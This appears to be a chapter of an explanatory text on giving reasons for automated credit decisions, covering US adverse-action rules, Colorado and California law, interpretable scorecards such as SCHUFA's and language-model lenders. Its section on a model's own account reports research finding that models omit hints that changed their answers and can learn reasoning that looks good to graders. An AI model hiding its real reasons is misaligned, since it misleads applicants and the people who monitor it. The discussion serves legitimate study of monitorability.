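For a model that only adds up points, this calculation gives exactly the Shapley shares. It doesn't quite work for Ana's model, because the commentary assumes that every factor has its own score, and the extra ten-point deduction depends on her payment record and address together. Shapley shares are probably the nearest equivalent, and the commentary allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison.

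### Ana's two notices

Only one of the ten applicants in the earlier table, applicant 3, scored at or slightly above 70. Compared with applicant 3, Ana lost points only for her missed payment. Compared with all ten applicants, or with the average approved applicant, she lost points for all three features. The lender could therefore send her either of these notices:

> **Notice 1.** We cannot approve your loan. The principal reasons are the missed payment on your record, your length of residence and your income.

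> **Notice 2.** We cannot approve your loan. The principal reason is the missed payment on your record.

If the missed payment is a clerical error, the second notice is more useful to her because it identifies the entry she needs to have corrected to get the loan. After reading the first, she might assume that she would have been refused anyway because of her address and income. If the record is correct, the first notice is more useful. She can't undo a missed payment, but she would pass with 3,000 euros more income and another year at her address, neither of which the second notice mentions.

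Both notices are probably lawful. Each can come from a comparison group that the commentary names, and the act generally protects lenders that follow the official commentary in good faith. The average approved applicant isn't one of the named groups, but that baseline produces the same three factors as all applicants do, so it should count as substantially similar. (The order of the factors differs, but the commentary doesn't prescribe one.)

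Whether a factor is "principal" depends on the comparison used, and the commentary allows both comparisons, so Ana could object to either notice without settling the matter. She could object that the second notice omits a principal reason. She lost ten of the 25 points for the missed payment only because she had moved recently, and when she is compared with all ten applicants, her address has the largest share of any factor. She could also object that the first notice includes her income, even though the lender approved somebody who earns less.

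The rule does exclude other notices. A letter that cited only her income would leave out the missed payment, which counted against her on every baseline in the earlier table. "You needed to earn 15,000 euros more" is a true counterfactual, but it would be unlawful as the only reason given.

### The CFPB's withdrawn circulars

In May 2022 the CFPB stated in a circular that a lender may not use a model if its complexity prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote on post hoc methods, the CFPB added that because these methods only approximate a model, the lender must be able to validate the approximation. It warned that this might be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

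A second circular, in September 2023, was about the last step of the procedure above. Regulation B includes a sample form that lists common reasons, and some lenders ticked whichever box came closest. The CFPB said this was not enough if the box didn't reflect the actual reason. For example, if a lender reduced someone's credit limit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

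The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, together with dozens of other guidance documents. The circulars had interpreted the law without adding to it, so the act, Regulation B and the official commentary still bind lenders. The commentary still required accurate reasons in August 2026. A proposal to amend Regulation B, published in November 2025, concerned discrimination claims and special lending programmes and proposed no changes to the notice rules.

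A lender therefore still breaks the rules if it cites a factor that a surrogate used but the model didn't. For example, it couldn't cite renting on the basis of the earlier surrogate that penalised renters. There is no longer an explicit federal statement that a lender must validate its explanation method. Applicants can still sue over an inaccurate notice, but they would have to discover the inaccuracy without access to the model.

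Chung and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the ECOA in effect rules out any black box whose main factors nobody can isolate. This probably overstates how much the law restricts lenders, because a lender can always use SHAP to produce a ranked list of factors, whatever the model. It is harder to know whether the list is accurate, and Ana's two notices show that two defensible lists can differ.

### Colorado and California

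Colorado and California have adopted broader rules that apply from 1 January 2027. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) replaces a 2024 law on AI that never took effect. California's rules are regulations under its consumer privacy act. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two regimes. Both cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Colorado's law also covers insurance, essential government services and public benefits.

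| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | those whose output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome | those that substantially replace human decision-making |
| Who must explain? | organisations of any size, including nonprofits | businesses with high revenue, or that handle or sell a lot of personal data |
| Before the decision | a short notice, which can be a public posting | a detailed notice of the data used, the role of the output and the right to opt out |
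| After the decision | within 30 days of an adverse outcome, without a request | when the person asks |
| What must the explanation contain? | the decision, the system's role in it, and how to get details and use one's rights | the system's purpose, how it processed the person's data, its output and how the business used that |
| What else can the person do? | correct wrong data, and get a human review where commercially reasonable | opt out or, if the business offers this instead, appeal to a human |

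In 2020 California's voters approved a ballot measure directing the state's privacy regulator to require "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase also used in the GDPR. But Ana would rarely benefit from this requirement as a borrower, because California's privacy act generally exempts data that lenders hold under federal financial privacy law. Colorado's law covers various data sets that California's rules exempt, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado publishes draft ADMT regulations* (2026) notes.

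Colorado's statute requires a description of the system's role but doesn't mention reasons. In August 2026 the state's attorney general published draft rules that would require an organisation to state the principal reasons specifically, disclose any score among them and identify the data behind the score (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, 2026). For example, a landlord who doubled a deposit would have to tell the tenant that a system had scored her 82 out of 100 for likely property damage, based on her rental history and credit score.

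The draft also says that an organisation breaks the law if it can't accurately explain the principal reasons why its system influenced the decision. This is very close to the position the CFPB had withdrawn a year earlier. The rule wouldn't apply to Ana's refusal, because a lender that sends the federal notice would only need to add instructions for getting details about the system and an explanation of her rights. The draft's strictest rule would therefore protect job applicants and tenants more than borrowers.

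The attorney general revised the draft in October and had until 1 January to adopt final rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, sets out the objections of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. One of them is to a new provision that would presume a system's output about someone materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at the output and the decision matches it.

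Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, since a trained employee may reach the same conclusion independently. That is true, and the objection applies equally to the German court's lightning-and-thunder rule. But the organisation can rebut the presumption, for instance with evidence that the employee independently reviewed substantial information. It can keep such evidence, whereas the applicant cannot see how the employee decided.

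Colorado's law helps Ana most after she reads the notice, when she can have the missed payment corrected and ask for a person to reconsider the refusal. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, and must look at the primary evidence rather than simply default to the system's output. The law requires this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could weaken the right for small loans. Ana can't enforce the right herself, because only the attorney general can bring a case under the law. Organisations usually get 60 days to fix a violation first.

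### A list of reasons or an account of the logic

The federal duty to list reasons is much less demanding than the European right to learn "the procedure and principles actually applied". A lender must give a local explanation, which it can generate automatically for every refusal once it has chosen a method and a baseline. It does not have to describe the model as a whole, and trade secrets are hardly an issue because the notice reveals little more than the names of a few features.

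Because the duty is so easy to meet, it can apply very widely. As under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, Ana wouldn't have to prove how automated the decision was, and she would get the notice within weeks. OQ and CK, the applicants in the two leading European cases, had to go to court to find out what they were entitled to know.

But the American applicant learns less. Unlike the European letter drafted earlier, neither American notice gives a figure or mentions that Ana's missed payment and recent move affect her score in combination. The lender also doesn't have to tell her why people who have missed a payment deserve a lower score. Regulation B requires a scoring system that uses an applicant's age to be statistically sound, but the lender doesn't have to show her the evidence.

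Because lenders don't have to explain how a factor counted, even an accurate reason can be useless. An applicant whose notice lists "number of credit accounts" can't tell whether she has too many or too few. If she closes one when she has too few, her next application may do worse.

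## Very simple models and very large ones: scorecards and language models

If a lender used a published points table, an American applicant whose notice lists "number of credit accounts" could look up whether she has too many or too few. At the opposite extreme, a lender could hand applications to a language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Nobody can read such a model's weights, but it will produce fluent reasons for any decision on request.

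### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin thinks that when a decision has serious consequences, people should use models they can read instead of explaining black boxes. Her argument depends most on the claim that readable models are usually as accurate as black boxes, or nearly so. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or the number of late payments, she finds that neural networks and other complex models often do no better than simple ones.

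Some of her evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the methods differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading the models, which exposed problems in the data and false assumptions about how it was produced.

Rudin also compares COMPAS, with its 130 or more factors, with three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

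1. Predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20.
2. Otherwise, predict an arrest for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences.
3. Otherwise, predict an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else, the prediction is no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rules and COMPAS had similar rates of both kinds of error. A program called CORELS found the rules by searching for the list that minimises

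share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Whoever sets λ therefore decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list.

Being readable doesn't make these rules acceptable. The first predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even if he has a clean record. But any defence lawyer could quickly see this and object, whereas Eric Loomis and the state of Wisconsin disagreed about how COMPAS used gender.

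Rudin also argues, as Babic and Cohen did later, that an explanation of a black box must sometimes be false. That is true of surrogates but not of a statement like "You would have got the loan without the missed payment". Her better objection to such a statement is that a true explanation can leave out too much. Her example is a heat map showing which parts of a picture an image classifier relied on. The map for "Siberian husky" can look essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute", so it doesn't explain why the classifier chose either.

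Rudin also thinks black boxes make it harder for people to do their part of the job. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so a judge has to combine that with the score, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. Long questionnaires also make typing errors more likely. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries would contain at least one error, compared with 3% for the three entries in Ana's model.

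### Objections to giving up black boxes

Rudin finds the commercial obstacle hardest to remove. A company can charge for every COMPAS score, but it is hard to see who would pay for three short rules. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model. She also proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least making companies report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Either policy would work better if outsiders could build those alternatives, because a company that wants to keep its black box has little reason to build a good one.

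Another objection is that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin replies that a well-designed score rewards real improvement, so people who try to raise it should become better borrowers. That seems right for paying bills on time but less convincing for staying longer in the same flat.

Readable models can also take more work. Finding the best short list of rules is a hard computing problem, and someone who knows the field has to decide which features make sense. Rudin thinks the extra work is a smaller burden than a flawed model would be. This may be true for society as a whole, but she also points out that the company behind a flawed score isn't harmed when the score leads to an excessive prison sentence.

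Her evidence on accuracy is suggestive but narrow. She has worked on many high-stakes problems and never met one that needed a black box, but that isn't a proof, and she was writing before tabular foundation models. She grants that deep learning has major advantages for images, although she thinks researchers can build some readability into those networks too. Text poses a similar problem for simple models. If Ana attached a letter about why she missed a payment, you couldn't interpret it with a short list of rules.

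### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA's new score applies something like Rudin's proposal to almost the entire adult population of Germany. According to Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, the agency cut about 250 data points to twelve criteria in March 2026. Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, lists the points for each:

| Criterion | Points | Who gets the most |
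|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | people with none on file |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | people with an old contract |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | people with an old card |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | people who have stayed 20 years or more |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | people with none, or none newer than two years |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and cards, past year | 0–117 | people with none |
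| Inquiries from outside banking, past year | 0–99 | people with none or one |
| New instalment loans, past year | 0–66 | people with none |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | people with no loan, or at most three years left |
| Instalment loan record | 0–19 | people who have properly paid off a loan |
| Mortgage | 0–55 | people with a mortgage or a guarantee |
| Identity check | 0–38 | people whose identity a bank, for example, has checked |

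The points add up to a total between 100 and 999, and no two criteria interact the way a missed payment and a recent move do in Ana's model.

Suppose Ana's missed payment had become a default in SCHUFA's sense, which requires, among other things, that the creditor sent at least two written reminders and that she did not dispute the bill. If she settled it six months ago, she gets 100 points for this criterion. SCHUFA raises this to 135 after one year and 152 after two, and deletes the record after three, giving her the full 264. If the default is a clerical error, correcting it today would add 164 points, whatever else is in her file. While a default is still open, SCHUFA calculates no score and only tells companies that the default exists.

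Here the overall logic and the local explanation are nearly the same. The table describes how SCHUFA treats everyone, and Ana's twelve numbers explain her result. She can read counterfactuals off the same table without a surrogate or a search program. The difference between her score and anyone else's is the sum of twelve differences, so Shapley shares wouldn't depend on the order in which values are replaced. They would still depend on the baseline, but Ana could choose it herself.

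Working out the effect of an action takes more care, because one action can affect several criteria. Someone who takes out a first instalment loan with a seven-year term loses 61 points for its remaining term and 9 for her loan record, plus whatever SCHUFA deducts for a new loan.

People can look all this up in a free online account before they apply for anything. For this score, that removes much of the practical harm of the German ruling that only people who have been refused may demand an explanation. Anyone can now copy the formula, but companies still need SCHUFA's files on 68 million people to use it, so publishing the points needn't ruin SCHUFA's business. This partly answers Rudin's worry about profit.

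It is hard to tell how much less accurate the new score is. Huertas reports SCHUFA's own claim that the score still predicts well and that tests by its customers confirm this. According to SCHUFA, 83% of people stay in the same score class, 9% move up and 8% move down. But these figures measure agreement with the old score, which is closer to fidelity than to accuracy.

### Why these points?

vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, describes complaints that advice centres received between March and May. It selected striking cases, so it can't show how common the problems are, but it does show what people still want to know once the points are public.

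Some people wanted to know why their rating had dropped with the new score, although nothing in their lives had changed. The points table can't be used to explain the drop, because the earlier rating came from a different model. One man with more than 300,000 euros available and no debts scored 695. His money didn't affect the score, because savings and income aren't among the twelve criteria.

Others understood the rule but objected to losing points for moving house or switching to a cheaper bank account. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" one asked. A 22-year-old complained that the score treated the normal circumstances of someone his age as a risk. SCHUFA doesn't use age itself, but up to 244 points depend on how long someone has had a bank contract, a credit card and an address. Jäger reports SCHUFA's reply that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a good or excellent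 score.

These people are asking for a justification, but the table contains only points. It doesn't show how often people who have just moved default compared with people who haven't. Some of the weights also reflect people's decisions about what is reasonable. SCHUFA says it cut the weight of inquiries from 40% to about 20% (the two inquiry criteria add up to 216 of the 999 points) because people now shop online and compare offers more. That may well be a sensible decision.

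The table doesn't contain a threshold either. Each company decides how many points it requires, and banks often add their own criteria, such as income.

Correcting an error can still be difficult, even for someone who knows which entry is wrong. One man disputed SCHUFA's record of how long he had lived at his address. SCHUFA asked him for a registration certificate that he would have to pay for, and didn't tell him where the wrong date came from. Most refused applicants don't know which entry to challenge.

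A refused applicant also has to find out whether the company used this score. In March 2026 only about a quarter of the companies that had bought SCHUFA's older industry scores were using the new one. SCHUFA expected this share to reach about half by the end of the year, and the older scores remain available until the end of 2028. In September the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* revealed that SCHUFA also runs further models, including a separate mortgage score (Hesse, *Neuer Schufa-Score*, 2026). SCHUFA rejects the charge that it is less transparent than it claims (Rhein-Zeitung, *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz*, 2026).

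According to *Schufa* (Schaaf, 2026), SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most since 20 November. The points table seems to do this for the new score. If a mortgage applicant's bank relied on the mortgage score instead, the table would accurately explain the new score but not the one the bank used.

### Instructions and changed applications

Suppose Ana's lender replaces its formula with a language model. It sends the model her application and a page of instructions: "Consider income, payment record and time at the address. Refuse applicants who are unlikely to repay." The model generates the word "refuse".

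The page of instructions, together with any general policy the developer trained the model to follow, is the closest thing to an account of the model's overall logic. Ana could read both. But the instructions record what the lender wanted the model to do, and the model may not have followed them. It could respond to her surname or her spelling, though neither is in the instructions.

Somebody adopted the language model's instructions, but it isn't certain that the model applied them. *Chenery* raised the opposite problem for the original credit model, which may have applied a ground that nobody at the lender had adopted.

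For a local explanation, the lender can change something in Ana's application and run the model again. It has to make the change everywhere the information appears. If it deletes the missed payment from her record but leaves in the letter where she apologises for it, the model still has that information, so the test won't show how the missed payment affected the decision.

Language models usually also choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same application can get different answers. The lender therefore has to repeat both versions. In an invented test with 20 runs of each, the result might be:

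| Application | Refusals | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| As Ana sent it | 17 | 3 |
| Without the missed payment | 6 | 14 |

The missed payment clearly matters, but the lender can't truthfully tell Ana that she would have got the loan without it. It can only say that her chance would have risen from about 15% to about 70%. A lender can make the answer repeatable by switching off the random choice, but this would only hide how close the decision was.

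An auditor can test for discrimination in the same way, by swapping Ana's surname for others and counting the refusals.

### Tracing text to its source

"Example" can mean at least two things for a language model. It can mean a past application and decision that the lender included in the instructions to show the model what kind of answer to give. These examples are part of the input, so the lender can remove one and see whether the answer changes. "Example" can also mean a passage in the text that the model learned from.

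Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that looks for such passages among trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the steps:

1. Split the model's output into tokens.
2. Starting from each new word, find the longest stretch of output that also occurs, word for word, in the training text. A sorted index of the training text makes this fast.
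3. Adjust the ends of each stretch so that it doesn't cut a word in half.
4. Discard any stretch that lies inside a longer one.

For a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, the tool found matches such as "Born on March 30, 1968, in". A reader can then open the documents that contain those words and check the date.

That is useful for facts, but much less useful for explaining a refusal. If the letter to Ana contains the words "does not meet our current lending criteria", the tool might find them in thousands of documents, and the word "refuse" alone would match almost anything. These matches would show where the wording is common, but not why the model refused her.

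Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it was much worse than another method at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name breaks the match into short pieces that many documents share.

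*TRAK* (2023) had earlier tried a method closer to influence functions, which looks for the training examples that cause a model to produce a given fact. The test used facts that a model got right only after additional training on a set of short texts, and checked whether the method could find the texts that expressed each fact. A lending decision has no such text, because whatever the model learned about missed payments probably came from a huge number of documents, none of them about Ana.

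### The model's own account

A language model can also explain its decisions in words. If the lender asked the model why it refused Ana, it would produce a plausible paragraph. But it would generate the paragraph after the refusal and partly in response to it, so nothing ensures that the paragraph describes what caused the refusal.

Reasoning models seem more promising. Developers train them to generate intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. These steps can affect the decision, since the model generates its answer from all the text that comes before it.

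In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether the reasoning steps a model writes out are complete. They slipped hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the hint was usually missing from the written reasoning. In a loan decision, a surname could similarly turn an approval into a refusal while the written reasoning included only income and payment history.

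The models in that study are now old, but the problem remains in newer ones. In November 2026 Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that models' ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Refusing a loan is much easier than the tasks in such tests, so a model probably needs few or no written steps to do it.

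*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes readable reasoning as fortunate rather than inevitable, and lists several ways to lose it. For example, developers may accidentally let the reasoning influence a model's grades in training, and the model can then learn to produce reasoning that looks good to the grader.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a minimum condition for someone to monitor a model through its reasoning. The quantity

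I(Z; O | X)

measures how much the reasoning Z reveals about the output O to someone who already knows the input X. If the model generates "I have carefully weighed income, payment record and address" before approvals and refusals alike, the quantity is zero and the reasoning is useless. But a high value doesn't make the reasoning honest. "Her surname is unusual" and "her income is too low" could be equally good at predicting a refusal, whichever of them was behind it.

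The lender may not have the model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which checked suppliers' documentation in May, found that OpenAI gave customers summaries instead of the reasoning. Anthropic offered the full text or a summary, but some of its models showed neither by default. A summary only describes the explanation the model gave, and another model may have written it.

### Both extremes on the five tests

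| | Points table, with the person's own points | Language model: instructions | Language model: changed application | Language model: traced training text | Language model: its own written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True to the decision? | yes, if the company used this score | only if the model followed them | yes, as a statement about chances | no | unknown |
| Specific to the person? | yes | no | yes | hardly | yes |
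| Understandable? | yes | yes | yes | yes, but the relevance is unclear | yes |
| Useful for a challenge? | against wrong entries, and against a criterion if the person has other evidence | against an unlawful instruction | against wrong entries and forbidden factors | rarely | if they contain a factual mistake |
| Can an outsider check it? | yes, with the person's file | yes, with a stored copy | yes, with the stored model and many runs | only with the training data | not directly |

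A language model's written reasons do best on being about Ana and being understandable to her, which she can judge for herself. They do worst on being true to the decision and being possible to check, so she is likely to trust them too much. They are still useful as a list of things to test. If the reasons cite her missed payment, an ombudsman can remove it from the input, run the model 20 times, and see whether it refuses her less often.

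A lender can avoid most of these difficulties by using a points table to make the decision and the language model only to write the letter. The lender then has the true reasons on record before the model drafts the letter, and an ordinary program can check every factor and figure in the draft against the stored calculation. If the draft cites Ana's income but she lost 25 points for a missed payment, the lender can catch the mistake before sending the letter.
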